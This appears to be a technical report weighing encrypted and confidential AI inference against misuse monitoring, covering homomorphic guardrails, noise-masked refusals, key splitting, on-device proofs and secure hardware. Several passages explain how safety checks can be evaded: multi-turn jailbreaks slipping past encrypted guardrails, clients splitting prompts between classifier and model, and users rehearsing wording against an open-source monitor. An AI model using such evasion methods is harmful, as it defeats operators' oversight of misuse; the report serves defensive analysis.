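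Account data doesn't show what someone is using a model to do. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If the prompts had been encrypted, Anthropic might still have linked the accounts, but it could not have known that any of them was being used to build the swarm. The dating studio's personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, roughly two every second. An operator would notice that volume, but a popular, honest companion app would produce it too.

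An encrypted service does give the operator one more way to link accounts, since a banned user who returned with the same evaluation keys would be easy to recognise. Uploading new keys to avoid this would annoy someone on a home connection but hardly hinder a group with rented servers.

The police would lose less than the table may suggest. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. More than three quarters of the requests therefore didn't ask for conversations, and an operator of an encrypted service could still answer them. The operator could not answer the content requests or start an inquiry by reporting a conversation on its own initiative. Most of the 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material would presumably disappear too, because operators find such material by scanning what users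 upload.

The remaining possibility is to run the checks without letting anyone read the prompts, either on the ciphertexts themselves or inside secure hardware.

### The case against unread access

Anthropic makes the strongest case for being able to read the prompts sent to highly capable models. It argues that in biology, operators often can't tell from a single prompt whether the user wants to develop a vaccine or a weapon. A classifier strict enough to stop every dangerous request would also stop much useful research. Anthropic concludes that operators should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users and should keep data that lets them detect misuse.

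An operator could still check a laboratory's credentials before letting it send encrypted prompts. The case for keeping data readable is that a vetted user may later break the rules, or someone else may take over the account. Anthropic describes a criminal group that stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The group's requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

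Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, though its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, agreed that some risks appear only over time. For example, a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in a later one. OpenAI maintains that software can find such patterns without its staff seeing the conversations.

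The two companies now disagree less than they did, since both plan to let business customers store the data themselves. They still disagree about how much an operator's staff need to see, but both rely on software that reads the prompts. Neither endorses a service that prevents both the operator's staff and its software from reading them.

### The case against readable logs

Critics of monitoring see the logs themselves as a danger. Gloria Z warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that strict enforcement of AI rules could lead to mass surveillance, and calls the loss of privacy "one of the worst failure modes". De Mello Barreto shares the concern but supports some monitoring, and suggests that a law could limit scanning to signs of catastrophic misuse, ban the bulk transfer of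 unflagged conversations and let users sue over improper access.

The breaches and the court order described earlier support them. Government requests for user content are also growing quickly. OpenAI received 75 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It received almost twice as many requests in the following six months. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but no technical barrier prevents them from growing.

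Anthropic says that deletion after 30 days, restricted review and access logs limit the danger. These measures reduce what a curious employee can see and how much a thief can take at once. They offer less protection from a court, which can order a company to hand over or preserve whatever it has. Anthropic's policy allows for keeping data longer where the law requires it.

The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims accuse OpenAI of negligence for ignoring a warning in a user's prompts. If no one at OpenAI had been able to read the prompts, the company could hardly have been at fault for ignoring them. An operator might therefore want encryption to avoid liability rather than to protect its users' privacy, and lawmakers would have reason to be suspicious of it.

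Gloria Z doubts that society has to choose between privacy and preventing misuse. She proposes that operators could use secure hardware, which she considers more practical than fully homomorphic encryption, to require every run of a model to pass through safety filters and access controls without collecting anyone's conversations. The filters would still block misuse automatically, but investigators would lack the readable records that Anthropic and OpenAI used to reconstruct their cases.

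### When anyone can download the model

Encrypting access to Bel-0 adds hardly any risk, though none of these companies and writers appears to make this argument. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights Meta has published. At four bits per weight the model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Anyone who wants to misuse it in private can already do so, faster and without Bel-0's limit of 100 words per prompt. They can also retrain their copy so that it no longer refuses, which they can't do to the copy on Belfort's servers.

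The misuse cases include people with something to hide who run models themselves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write the software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. A Chinese researcher used Claude for software that selects military targets, including some in Taiwan, and also had a self-hosted model connected to that software.

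Both of them still used Claude for the programming, presumably because they found it better at that work than the models they could run privately. An encrypted Claude would have given them its abilities without the risk of discovery. So the argument applies only to models that are already public and doesn't support encrypting access to stronger ones.

It also becomes weaker as public models grow. The largest need several data-centre GPUs, which many people can't afford or operate. An encrypted service would give those people private access to a model they could download but not run. A well-funded group would gain little, since it could rent the same hardware, though the rental company might ask questions.

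### What the disagreement turns on

How much harm monitoring prevents is still unknown. Anthropic's classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, which by Anthropic's estimate provided mostly clerical help. But the Yemeni group had already built a simulation program that works without Claude, the virology platform reopened within days, and OpenAI's review of Van Rootselaar's account didn't prevent the shooting. Reading her prompts did produce a warning, and the failure was in the decision about how to respond. The published figures can't answer the question because the companies know how many accounts they ban but not how many of those users continue elsewhere.

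The participants disagree less about capability than they appear to. Anthropic requires retention only for its Covered Models and still offers eligible customers zero retention for the others. It evidently considers some models safe enough without stored records, although its real-time classifiers continue to run. Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable than any model on Anthropic's list. Nobody yet has to choose between encryption and monitoring for the most dangerous models, because those models are too large to run on encrypted prompts at a useful speed. That will change if encrypted inference becomes fast enough for them.

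Where to draw the line is less clear. All the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models below the threshold for mandatory retention, except for one case of copying Claude's abilities into another model. Anthropic says its strongest models were nearly absent because they have additional safeguards. But the rocket software and the poxvirus application show that weaker models can also help with work that Anthropic wants to stop.

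The last disagreement is about who may demand to see a conversation. Anthropic wants access for a few reviewers, de Mello Barreto would give the government access through legal process, and OpenAI's business customers want to decide for themselves. An operator with readable logs can try to give some of these parties access and refuse others, though a thief may steal the logs or a court may order their release. If only the client holds the key, the user decides in every case. Police with a warrant could still search a suspect's phone, but no one could identify suspects by searching all users' prompts.

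## Can misuse checks run on encrypted prompts?

A safety classifier is a neural network, so a server that can run a language model on an encrypted prompt can run a classifier on it too. The classifier's verdict is also encrypted, and the operator has no key to read it. In *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the server still uses the encrypted verdict by putting it into a formula that returns the model's answer if the prompt seems harmless and a refusal if it doesn't.

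Min and colleagues make the usual assumption that the server is semi-honest. Unlike most work on encrypted inference, they also consider a client that means harm. This client may encrypt any prompt, including a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training), and may search the decrypted result for traces of an answer that the server withheld. They do assume that the client carries out the encryption correctly.

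Hybrid encryption makes no difference to the checks, which begin after transciphering.

### From a score to a gate

A guardrail typically gives each prompt a score p and compares it with a threshold δ. Suppose that scores above δ mean the prompt is safe. CKKS has no comparison operation, so the server uses a polynomial, sgn, that approximates the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. It then computes the gate

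g = (1 + sgn(p − δ)) / 2,

which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one.

Polynomials are continuous, so they can only approximate the sign function, which jumps at zero. The usual solution is to apply several low-degree polynomials in a row, each pushing values further from zero. A simple one is (3x − x³)/2. Applied repeatedly to 0.2, it gives 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943 and 0.995. But a score only 0.01 above the threshold reaches just 0.114 after the same six rounds, so g would be 0.56, which is neither a clear yes nor a clear no.

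Min and colleagues use three stronger polynomials, of degrees 15, 27 and 29. Composed, they have degree 11,745 and use about 14 of the 17 levels that a ciphertext has after bootstrapping. Scores very near the threshold still give an intermediate gate value.

### Why the refusal needs noise

The server represents each token it generates as an encrypted one-hot vector, Y. It also prepares a refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", as a series of vectors R. For every position in the answer, it returns

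Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise.

The output is the model's token if g is exactly 1 and the refusal if g is exactly 0. In practice g is slightly off from these values, and Min and colleagues show the danger with a vocabulary of four tokens. In their example, the model has chosen token 1, the refusal is token 4, and g is 0.01 for the harmful prompt.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
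| gY | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − g)R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sum without noise | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Noise | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Result | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

An honest client picks the largest entry, token 4, and displays the refusal. Without the noise, a dishonest client would notice the 0.01 and know that the model had chosen token 1. By doing this at every position, it could read the entire forbidden answer. With the noise, token 3 has the second-largest value, so the 0.01 no longer stands out.

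The server draws new noise for every token and keeps it secret. It multiplies the noise by 1 − g, so an answer that passes the check receives hardly any noise.

This protection has two gaps that Min and colleagues don't test. If a score is very close to the threshold, both tokens get a value near one half, which small noise can't hide. And if a client sends the same prompt many times, the trace of the answer stays the same while the noise averages out. The server can't tell that two encrypted prompts are identical, so it would have to limit the number of requests.

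### What the three checks read

Min and colleagues adapted three existing guardrails, which base their verdicts on different information.

The server checks the prompt with Llama Guard, a separate language model with eight billion parameters, trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. It runs the model under encryption up to the first word of the verdict, then subtracts the score for "unsafe" from the score for "safe". The prompt passes the check if the difference is positive.

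JBShield uses the main model's internal representation of the prompt, the 4,096 numbers that the last layer produces for the final token. Beforehand, the operator uses unencrypted sample prompts to find the direction in which these numbers typically shift when a prompt is harmful, and the direction in which they shift when it is a jailbreak. For a new prompt, the server subtracts an average representation and calculates the cosine similarity between the remainder and each direction, which measures how closely they align. For example, if the remainder were (3, 4) and the harmful direction (0, 1), the cosine similarity would be 4/5 = 0.8. JBShield blocks a prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

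GradSafe checks prompts using gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust a model's weights. The server calculates how certain weights would have to change to make the model more likely to comply with the prompt. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe compares the new ones with stored examples. The weights never change, but the server still has to work backwards through the model, using intermediate results it saved on the way forward.

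The last two checks need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't normally have. The operator does, although under encryption, and can reuse numbers that the server has to compute anyway.

None of the three applies to the answer. Min and colleagues left out checks on the answer because they can't begin until it is complete and would add to an already long wait. A prompt that looks innocent but produces a harmful answer would therefore get through.

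Llama Guard also needs the prompt in a different format from the main model, wrapped in its own instructions. If the client prepared both versions, it could send Llama Guard a harmless prompt and the main model a harmful one. A protocol can assume that clients won't do this, but a real client might, so a real server should build both versions from a single encrypted prompt.

### How well they work

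Min and colleagues tested the system on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the main model. They used six types of jailbreak prompts and conversations, 2,215 in total, and 1,805 harmless prompts. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. The percentages in the table are averages over the six types.

| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
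| Attacks blocked | none | 61.3% | 23.0% | 37.7% |
| Attacks that got a harmful answer | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Harmless prompts refused | not measured | 33 of 1,805 | 1 of 1,805 | 3 of 1,805 |
| Extra GPU memory | none | about 140 GiB, or none if shared | about 5 GiB | about 110 GiB |
| Extra waiting time | none | none | none | none |

The first row makes the guardrails look more effective than they were, because most of the attacks they blocked would have failed anyway. Without a guardrail, about 297 of 2,215 attempts produced harmful answers, based on the percentages for the separate types. Llama Guard prevented 70 of these, GradSafe three and JBShield none.

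All three did worst on the 600 conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. They let at least 98.5 percent of these through, and Llama Guard prevented one of 98 harmful answers.

The encrypted guardrails gave the same result as their unencrypted versions 99.7 percent of the time, so the errors come from the checks themselves rather than from encryption. A better check would probably keep most of its accuracy under encryption.

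Better internal checks exist. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations at every token, using more than a million labelled examples. It detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, against 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. Those results come from unencrypted activations and a different kind of misuse, so they can't be compared with those in the table. But they suggest that JBShield's poor performance is weak evidence about internal checks in general. Under encryption, a classifier that updates its state at every token would need repeated bootstrapping, although it is tiny compared with the model it monitors.

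The checks added no waiting time because they ran on the second GPU while the first was still generating the 200-token answer. This depends on the answer being long. If the model only had to name a category, the checks could easily finish after the answer. A service that streams its answers would also have to hold back the first tokens until the checks finished.

Llama Guard can avoid the extra memory by sharing ciphertexts with the main model. Each ciphertext has room for 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens, and the server applies the guardrail's weights to some of the slots and the main model's weights to the others. This reduces the number of prompts the server can process at once from 16 unchecked to eight checked. But users with separate keys can't share a ciphertext, so if each sends one prompt at a time, 15 of the 16 prompt spaces are empty anyway, and the guardrail can use one of them with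 little overhead.

### Refusing without knowing

Because g stays encrypted, the operator never finds out that its server refused a prompt. The operator therefore can't suspend someone who has sent hundreds of refused prompts, investigate what they wanted, or even count refusals across the service.

In the earlier example of 300 jailbreak attempts, closing the account after 20 attempts cut the attacker's chance of success from 78 percent to about 10 percent. If the account stayed open and an encrypted guardrail blocked 70 of every 297 successful attempts, as Llama Guard did, the chance would fall only to 68 percent.

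Mistaken refusals are also harder to correct. The operator can't find them by reviewing a sample of blocked prompts, so it relies on users who are willing to share what they wrote.

*FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a faster method for private inference with two servers, acknowledges that such methods may make abuse harder to prevent. It suggests access control, rate limits and checks at the point where someone is meant to see the output. Output checks suit a company whose employees use an encrypted model, since the company could check the decrypted answers on its own machines, but they don't help when the only person who sees the output is the one misusing the model.

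### Telling the operator one bit

The operator could recover some of this by learning only the gate, which is one bit per prompt. It could then count refusals and suspend accounts with too many.

Only the client has the key to decrypt that bit, and it could lie about the result. The server could make lying difficult by picking two secret random numbers for each prompt, say 4,817 for "allowed" and 9,302 for "blocked", and using the gate to put one of them into the encrypted result. The client decrypts the number and returns it. A client that gets 9,302 doesn't know which number means "allowed", and the operator will notice if it doesn't reply. The server would have to push the gate very close to 0 or 1 first, because a mixture of the two numbers would reveal something about both.

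Researchers have built similar systems for email. *Pretzel* (Gupta, Fingler and colleagues, 2016) has the mail provider and the user's device run spam filtering together, so the provider doesn't need to read the messages. *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (Wang, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption with special keys, each of which reveals the result of one particular function of the data but not the data itself. This would suit a misuse check very well, because the operator could hold such a key and would not need the client's help. But the scheme handles only quadratic functions, which can't chain one multiplication after another, and Llama Guard needs many multiplications in each layer.

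How much one bit reveals depends on who chooses the question. A full Bel-0 prompt is 2,176 bits, so an operator that kept the ciphertext and could get honest answers to 2,176 yes-or-no questions about it could read the whole prompt. It could also ask a single question unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt mentions a certain politician. The semi-honest model excludes this problem by assumption, but real users would need evidence that the server ran the agreed check and ran it only once.

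One safeguard is to record everything the operator learns. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that releases user data to a provider only after recording its exact contents in a log the user can inspect. The system relies on secure hardware rather than homomorphic encryption.

An unflagged prompt also reveals information. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy technologies, points out that when a scanner on someone's phone reports nothing, the authorities still learn that it found nothing illegal. For a broad misuse check, this loss of privacy seems minor. Llama Guard flagged one in 73 prompts from a set of everyday requests, so "not flagged" describes almost everything people write. The loss would be serious if the check looked for something narrow, such as support for a banned party.

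At the same rate, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would collect about eight flags a month, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. An attacker who made 300 attempts would collect about 150 if the guardrail flagged half of them, which is roughly the share of all 2,215 attacks that Llama Guard blocked. Counting flags would easily separate these two users, but it would not have exposed the group in Yemen that split its rocket software into innocent-looking tasks, because few of those tasks would have raised a flag.

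### Splitting the key

If neither the client nor the operator should decide alone what gets decrypted, several parties can each hold a share of the key. In the toy scheme from the start of the report, the secret key was 57. A dealer can split it using the line 57 + 20x, which equals the key at x = 0. One party gets the value at x = 1, which is 77, and another gets the value at x = 2, which is 97. Together they can recover the key, because 2 × 77 − 97 = 57, but neither value alone gives any information about it.

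The parties don't have to put the key back together to decrypt something.

1. The first party multiplies 1,300 by its share, 77. The remainder on division by 10,001 is 90.
2. The second party multiplies 1,300 by its share, 97. The remainder is 6,088.
3. Anyone can combine the results: 5,931 + 2 × 90 − 6,088 = 23, and the last digit is 3.

As described so far, this isn't safe, because anyone who sees the 90 and the public number 1,300 can work out that the share is 77. To prevent this, each party adds noise to its result. In the toy example, the noise is a random multiple of ten. If the first party sends 120 and the second sends 6,108, the sum is 63, which still ends in 3.

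If a third party were added at x = 3, any two of the three could decrypt. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for up to 512 parties. When any 16 of them are enough to decrypt, preparing a ciphertext takes half a second, each party's step takes 3.7 milliseconds and combining the results takes 0.5 milliseconds. The parties don't need to be online at the same time. In one intended use, which is close to a misuse check, a committee decrypts only a chosen result, such as the bit that shows whether a payment succeeded.

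Tulva doesn't directly support CKKS, because its method requires decryption to give an exact message. It also relies on a trusted dealer who knows the whole key at the beginning. Other prototypes split CKKS keys without a dealer. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites fitted a medical model to their pooled data, and the result matched the unencrypted one to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a similar method to adapt a model to data from several owners. In the tested versions of both, however, every party had to take part in every decryption, so one absent party could block it. The noise that protects the shares also reduces CKKS's precision, but this hardly matters for a verdict, which only has to be recognisable as 0 or 1.

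Zama, a French company that makes homomorphic encryption software, already operates a shared key for blockchain applications. According to Zama's *KMS*, 13 organisations hold the shares, and nine of them might be needed for a decryption. A gateway first checks whether the application has permission, and the organisations sign the result. Zama reports that creating the key in November 2025 took about 55 hours and that each organisation sent 10.5 terabytes of data. Smart (2026) announced in *TFHE (FHE), ZHEnith (ZK) and Nexus (MPC)* that the company intends to submit its methods for distributed keys to the US standards agency.

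That effort would be infeasible for each user of a chatbot, but everyone could share one key, as Zama's users do. The operator would then store a single set of evaluation keys, users would not have to upload their own, and the server could pack prompts from different people into one ciphertext. To deliver an answer, the committee would convert it to encryption under a key that only the recipient holds.

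However, enough committee members acting together could read every prompt ever sent to the service. This might happen if a court ordered it or if intruders broke into several members' systems. Giving the user a key share that every decryption requires would prevent this, but it would also let a malicious user block the verdict.

The committee would also have trouble knowing what it was decrypting. An encrypted verdict looks like an encrypted piece of a prompt, so a dishonest operator could submit part of a prompt as a verdict. On a blockchain, others can repeat the computation because the program and the encrypted inputs are public. This is hard to do with a language model because its weights are usually secret and even one encrypted run takes a lot of computation. Committee members would therefore need proof of where the ciphertext came from.

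### Checking on the user's device

The third possibility is to check the prompt before encrypting it. The client runs the classifier on the unencrypted text, which is far faster than running it on ciphertexts, and sends the encrypted prompt only if it passes. Since a user could alter the software, the client also has to prove that it ran the required classifier on the same text it encrypted. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the text.

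Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, developed this idea for networks, such as a school's, whose operators want to block certain sites even though the traffic is encrypted. The user's device proves that its traffic complies with the policy. In a later version, they report that the network can check a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the device needs several seconds to create one, or tens of seconds for some policies, and may have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues then built Zombie, the first complete system of this type, which prepares most of the proof while the device is idle. They describe it as on the verge of being practical.

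Proving that a language model judged a prompt harmless takes far more work than proving that a web address is not on a list of forbidden ones. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports 15 minutes for one proof with a 13-billion-parameter model. Polyhedra, a company that sells such proofs, reports about 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a single processor core. At that rate, a proof for a 128-token prompt could take more than five hours, unless it handled many tokens together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of technical methods for governing AI, rates proofs of this kind as still needing research and development. A much smaller classifier would take less time, since Polyhedra reports 2.2 seconds for an image network with 15 million parameters, but small classifiers are also easier to fool.

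The client has to prove that the text it checked is the text it encrypted, so the proof must cover the encryption too. The hybrid split could make this part easier, because the work in many proof systems depends mainly on the number of multiplications of secret values, and ciphers such as PASTA have few of them. By the steps given earlier, PASTA-3 needs about 1,000 to encrypt a block of 128 numbers, enough for a full Bel-0 prompt. The client would also have to prove that it used the same key that it uploaded in homomorphically encrypted form at the start. Both proofs are small compared with the one for the classifier, so the saving would matter only if the classifier were small too.

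A check on the device has another weakness that faster proofs won't fix. The user has a copy of the classifier and can try different wordings until one passes, without sending the operator anything. With HE-Guardrail, each attempt at least counts against a rate limit. Secure hardware can attest to a check with much less computation than a proof requires. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware signs a statement that a known guardrail ran before the response.

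### The quarrel over client-side scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) objected to this and similar plans in *Bugs in our Pockets*. The fourteen security researchers included Ronald Rivest, who had helped propose computing on encrypted data in 1978. They argue that antivirus software protects a device's owner, whereas a scanner of this kind "acts against the user". Once the scanner is in place, they expect governments to demand that companies search for other material, which only a policy decision would prevent. Users can't inspect the list of targets, and criminals can learn to evade the scan. The researchers conclude that encrypting a message is then irrelevant, since the scanner has already examined it.

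Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, replied in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They accept that the effect on privacy is a central question, but they don't think the risks are unprecedented or make scanning "axiomatically unwise". They think scanning also benefits users, for instance by blocking abuse images sent to them or warning a child who is about to share one. They add that a report to moderators and the police is only one possible response to a detection.

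HE-Guardrail refuses prompts without reporting them to anyone. This addresses the fear of surveillance better than Apple's plan did, but it doesn't address the fear that the list of prohibited subjects will grow. An operator could add lawful but unwelcome subjects to an encrypted guardrail, and users would see only that the model had started to refuse them. If the classifier ran on users' devices, experts could at least examine it, although Abelson and colleagues doubt that this is easy on a phone.

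The objection is strongest for private messages and stored photos, which no company would otherwise examine. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model today already lets the operator's software read it, so a check that reveals one bit, or nothing, would give them more privacy than they have now, though less than running a model at home. The argument about expanding lists applies to prompts too, and encryption can't settle it, because it hides the prompt from the operator without limiting what the operator's classifier checks for.

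## Can secure hardware give both privacy and monitoring?

With secure hardware, the operator's machine decrypts the prompt only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep the machine's owner out. The model runs there on unencrypted data at close to normal speed, and a misuse classifier can check the same text. But the user has to trust the chip, the people with physical access to it and the software running in the TEE.

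### A private query step by step

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes what a TEE has to provide. The hardware keeps all other software out of the TEE's memory, including the operating system, which can normally read anything on the machine. It also disables debugging tools and signs a statement of which code is running, called an attestation, that others can check remotely.

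As the machine starts, the processor measures each program before running it. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one byte of the program changes, and combines it with the record so far:

new record = hash(old record, hash(next program)).

The operator can't later remove programs from this record or reorder them. The chip then signs the record with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip.

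In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré present a prototype chat service that uses these features. A query goes through six steps.

1. The client and the TEE exchange newly generated public keys and compute a shared secret for this chat.
2. The client requests an attestation. The processor and the GPU sign reports showing that they are genuine chips in confidential mode, and which software the processor loaded.
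3. The client checks the signatures and compares the software's hash with the published one. If they differ, it stops before sending anything.
4. The client encrypts the prompt with the shared secret. The operator's other machines pass on the ciphertext but can't read it.
5. The TEE decrypts the prompt and runs the model.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer, and the client decrypts it.

The attestation has to be fresh, so the client should send a random number for the chip to sign. The security firm Trail of Bits found that Meta's service for private AI in WhatsApp lacked this protection, so an attacker could have reused an old attestation. Meta has since fixed the flaw. The attestation also has to cover the TEE's public key. Otherwise the operator could forward a genuine attestation from one machine while the client exchanged keys with another.

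Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with its own TEE. In the prototype, the processor's TEE decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can decrypt the prompt, which leaves less software for the user to trust. The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where some of the underlying code is closed-source, so its users had to trust Microsoft too.

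### How much speed it costs

Biderman and colleagues timed models on an H100 with the protection on and off. Averaged across batch sizes, a model with three billion parameters handled 22 percent fewer queries per second with it on, and one with 32 billion handled 0.3 percent fewer. The hardware encrypts data whenever it passes between the processor and the GPU, and a large model spends more of its time computing between these transfers. Models with eight billion parameters, the size of Bel-0, slowed by about 4.6 percent in batches of four to 16 requests.

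The attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. If an ordinary model is 70 times as fast as Bel-0, it writes a 100-token answer in under a second, so the user would wait longer for the attestation than for the answer.

A commercial service might slow down by more than these figures. The slowdown grew significantly in batches of 32 or more requests. Biderman and colleagues consider such batches unusual for chat, but a busy operator has good reason to use them. The largest models also need many GPUs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of the connections between GPUs from their guide.

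Keeping the weights outside the TEE is one way around the size problem. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues split the work between a TEE that the client controls and ordinary GPUs. The TEE computes functions such as softmax, while the GPUs multiply by the weights and receive only masked numbers. Suppose the TEE holds the secret numbers 5 and 2, and the operator's weights are 3 and 4. The correct result is then 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23.

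1. During setup, the TEE sends the GPU a public base, (1, 1), and the GPU returns 1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 7.
2. The TEE picks a secret multiplier, 6, adds (6, 6) to its numbers and sends (11, 8).
3. The GPU returns 11 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 65.
4. The TEE subtracts 6 × 7 = 42 and gets 23.

Huang and colleagues report that known attacks could reconstruct over 97.5 percent of tokens without this masking and an average of 1.34 percent with it, and that the masking did not change the model's output. But the formula gives both numbers the same mask, so subtracting one from the other on the GPU removes the mask and reveals the difference between the secret numbers (11 − 8 = 5 − 2 = 3). In the full-size system, the base also has fewer rows than each token has numbers, so some combinations of the secret numbers stay unmasked. A larger base would prevent this leak, but it would let the client's side work out the weights.

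### Software that reads what staff can't

An operator can run its misuse classifier in the same TEE as the model. The classifier runs on plain text, so it doesn't need the polynomials and shared decryption keys that checks under homomorphic encryption require. The attested code determines what leaves the TEE, which might be an alert category, a count of flags for each account or nothing. After 20 of the 300 jailbreak attempts in the earlier example, the code could signal the operator to close the account without revealing what the user had written.

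The code could also store encrypted conversations and compare them later. This might catch a project split across conversations, like the Yemeni group's rocket software. But software detects only what it was designed to detect, and an automated check for dangerous biology would probably have missed the remarks about frustrated customers that exposed the virology platform.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that this kind of infrastructure can improve both privacy and safety, and that guardrails can be strong without giving staff routine access to conversations. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

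OpenAI began testing such a service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and OpenAI offers the service alongside Private Safety Processing, its system for finding misuse across conversations. For now, ordinary ChatGPT users don't get Private Inference, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer plans either.

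OpenAI has also said it wants to make consumer conversations inaccessible even to itself. In the same 2025 statement, it said automated systems might still pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The TEE would then need a rule for when to release conversations, and users' privacy would depend on how narrow that rule was.

### ZDR-lite

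A proposal called ZDR-lite, a relaxed form of zero data retention (ZDR), would have the operator and the customer agree on that rule in advance. The operator would keep conversations, but only as ciphertext that it can't decrypt.

1. The customer and the operator sign a plan that lists the permitted questions and the form of the answers.
2. A TEE creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. Only the same code on the same chip can recover the private key.
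3. The operator encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores the ciphertext.
4. To check for misuse, the operator sends the TEE the signed plan, the stored ciphertexts and a question. The TEE rejects any question outside the plan. Otherwise an open-source language model inside it reads the conversations, and the TEE releases only the agreed output.

In the developers' example, an operator may ask what percentage of a user's chats concern work. The operator gets only totals, without names or original text, and each total must cover at least three conversations. For misuse checks, the plan could limit the output to a single bit.

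That limit applies to each run, so the plan also has to restrict the number of runs. Otherwise, the operator could reconstruct a prompt bit by bit. The third step has a larger weakness, because an operator that encrypts the conversations itself has already had them in readable form. To hide them from the operator, ZDR-lite would need a model that also runs in a TEE and encrypts its own logs.

The proposal lets customers appeal false alarms. A customer can suggest a second question, such as whether a suspicious name is an internal product name. The TEE checks the conversation again and releases only the result, so the customer can clear the flag without showing anyone the text.

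Since the monitoring model is open-source, a customer could practise on a copy until they found wording that fooled it. To make this harder, the TEE could pick one of several models at random, or each side could add a filter that the other can't inspect. The current prototype runs the whole procedure in a real TEE, but it isn't ready to protect real data, because anyone can log in as either party.

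### What Apple, Meta and Google offer

Since 2024, Apple has used Private Cloud Compute for the heavier tasks of its AI features. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google with Private AI Compute.

Apple sends requests through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, which remove the user's network address. Apple can't link a request to a person as long as the relays don't collude with it. That is more than Bel-0 offers. But an operator that can't link requests to people also can't ban someone for repeated misuse, unless the system adds another way to recognise accounts.

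These services are hard for outsiders to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running language models in TEEs, calls Apple's design the state of the art. It finds Google's promises difficult to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program.

Published source code helps only if other people can compile it into exactly the program that the operator runs. Otherwise they can't check the compiled program's hash against the one in the attestation. Trail of Bits rated the lack of such reproducible builds at Meta a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. By late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had made their builds fully reproducible. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data, as Kerner (2026)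 reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

### Attacks on the chip and the code

Researchers showed in 2025 that a device costing less than $1,000, inserted between the processor and its memory chips, could break the protections of trusted execution environments (TEEs) from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Some TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can then recognise repeated values without knowing the key.

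Chip makers respond that they don't claim to protect against most physical attacks of this kind. That may satisfy a company that rents machines from a reputable cloud provider and fears only other tenants or remote intruders. It is much less reassuring when the threat is the operator, which owns the machines and controls the building.

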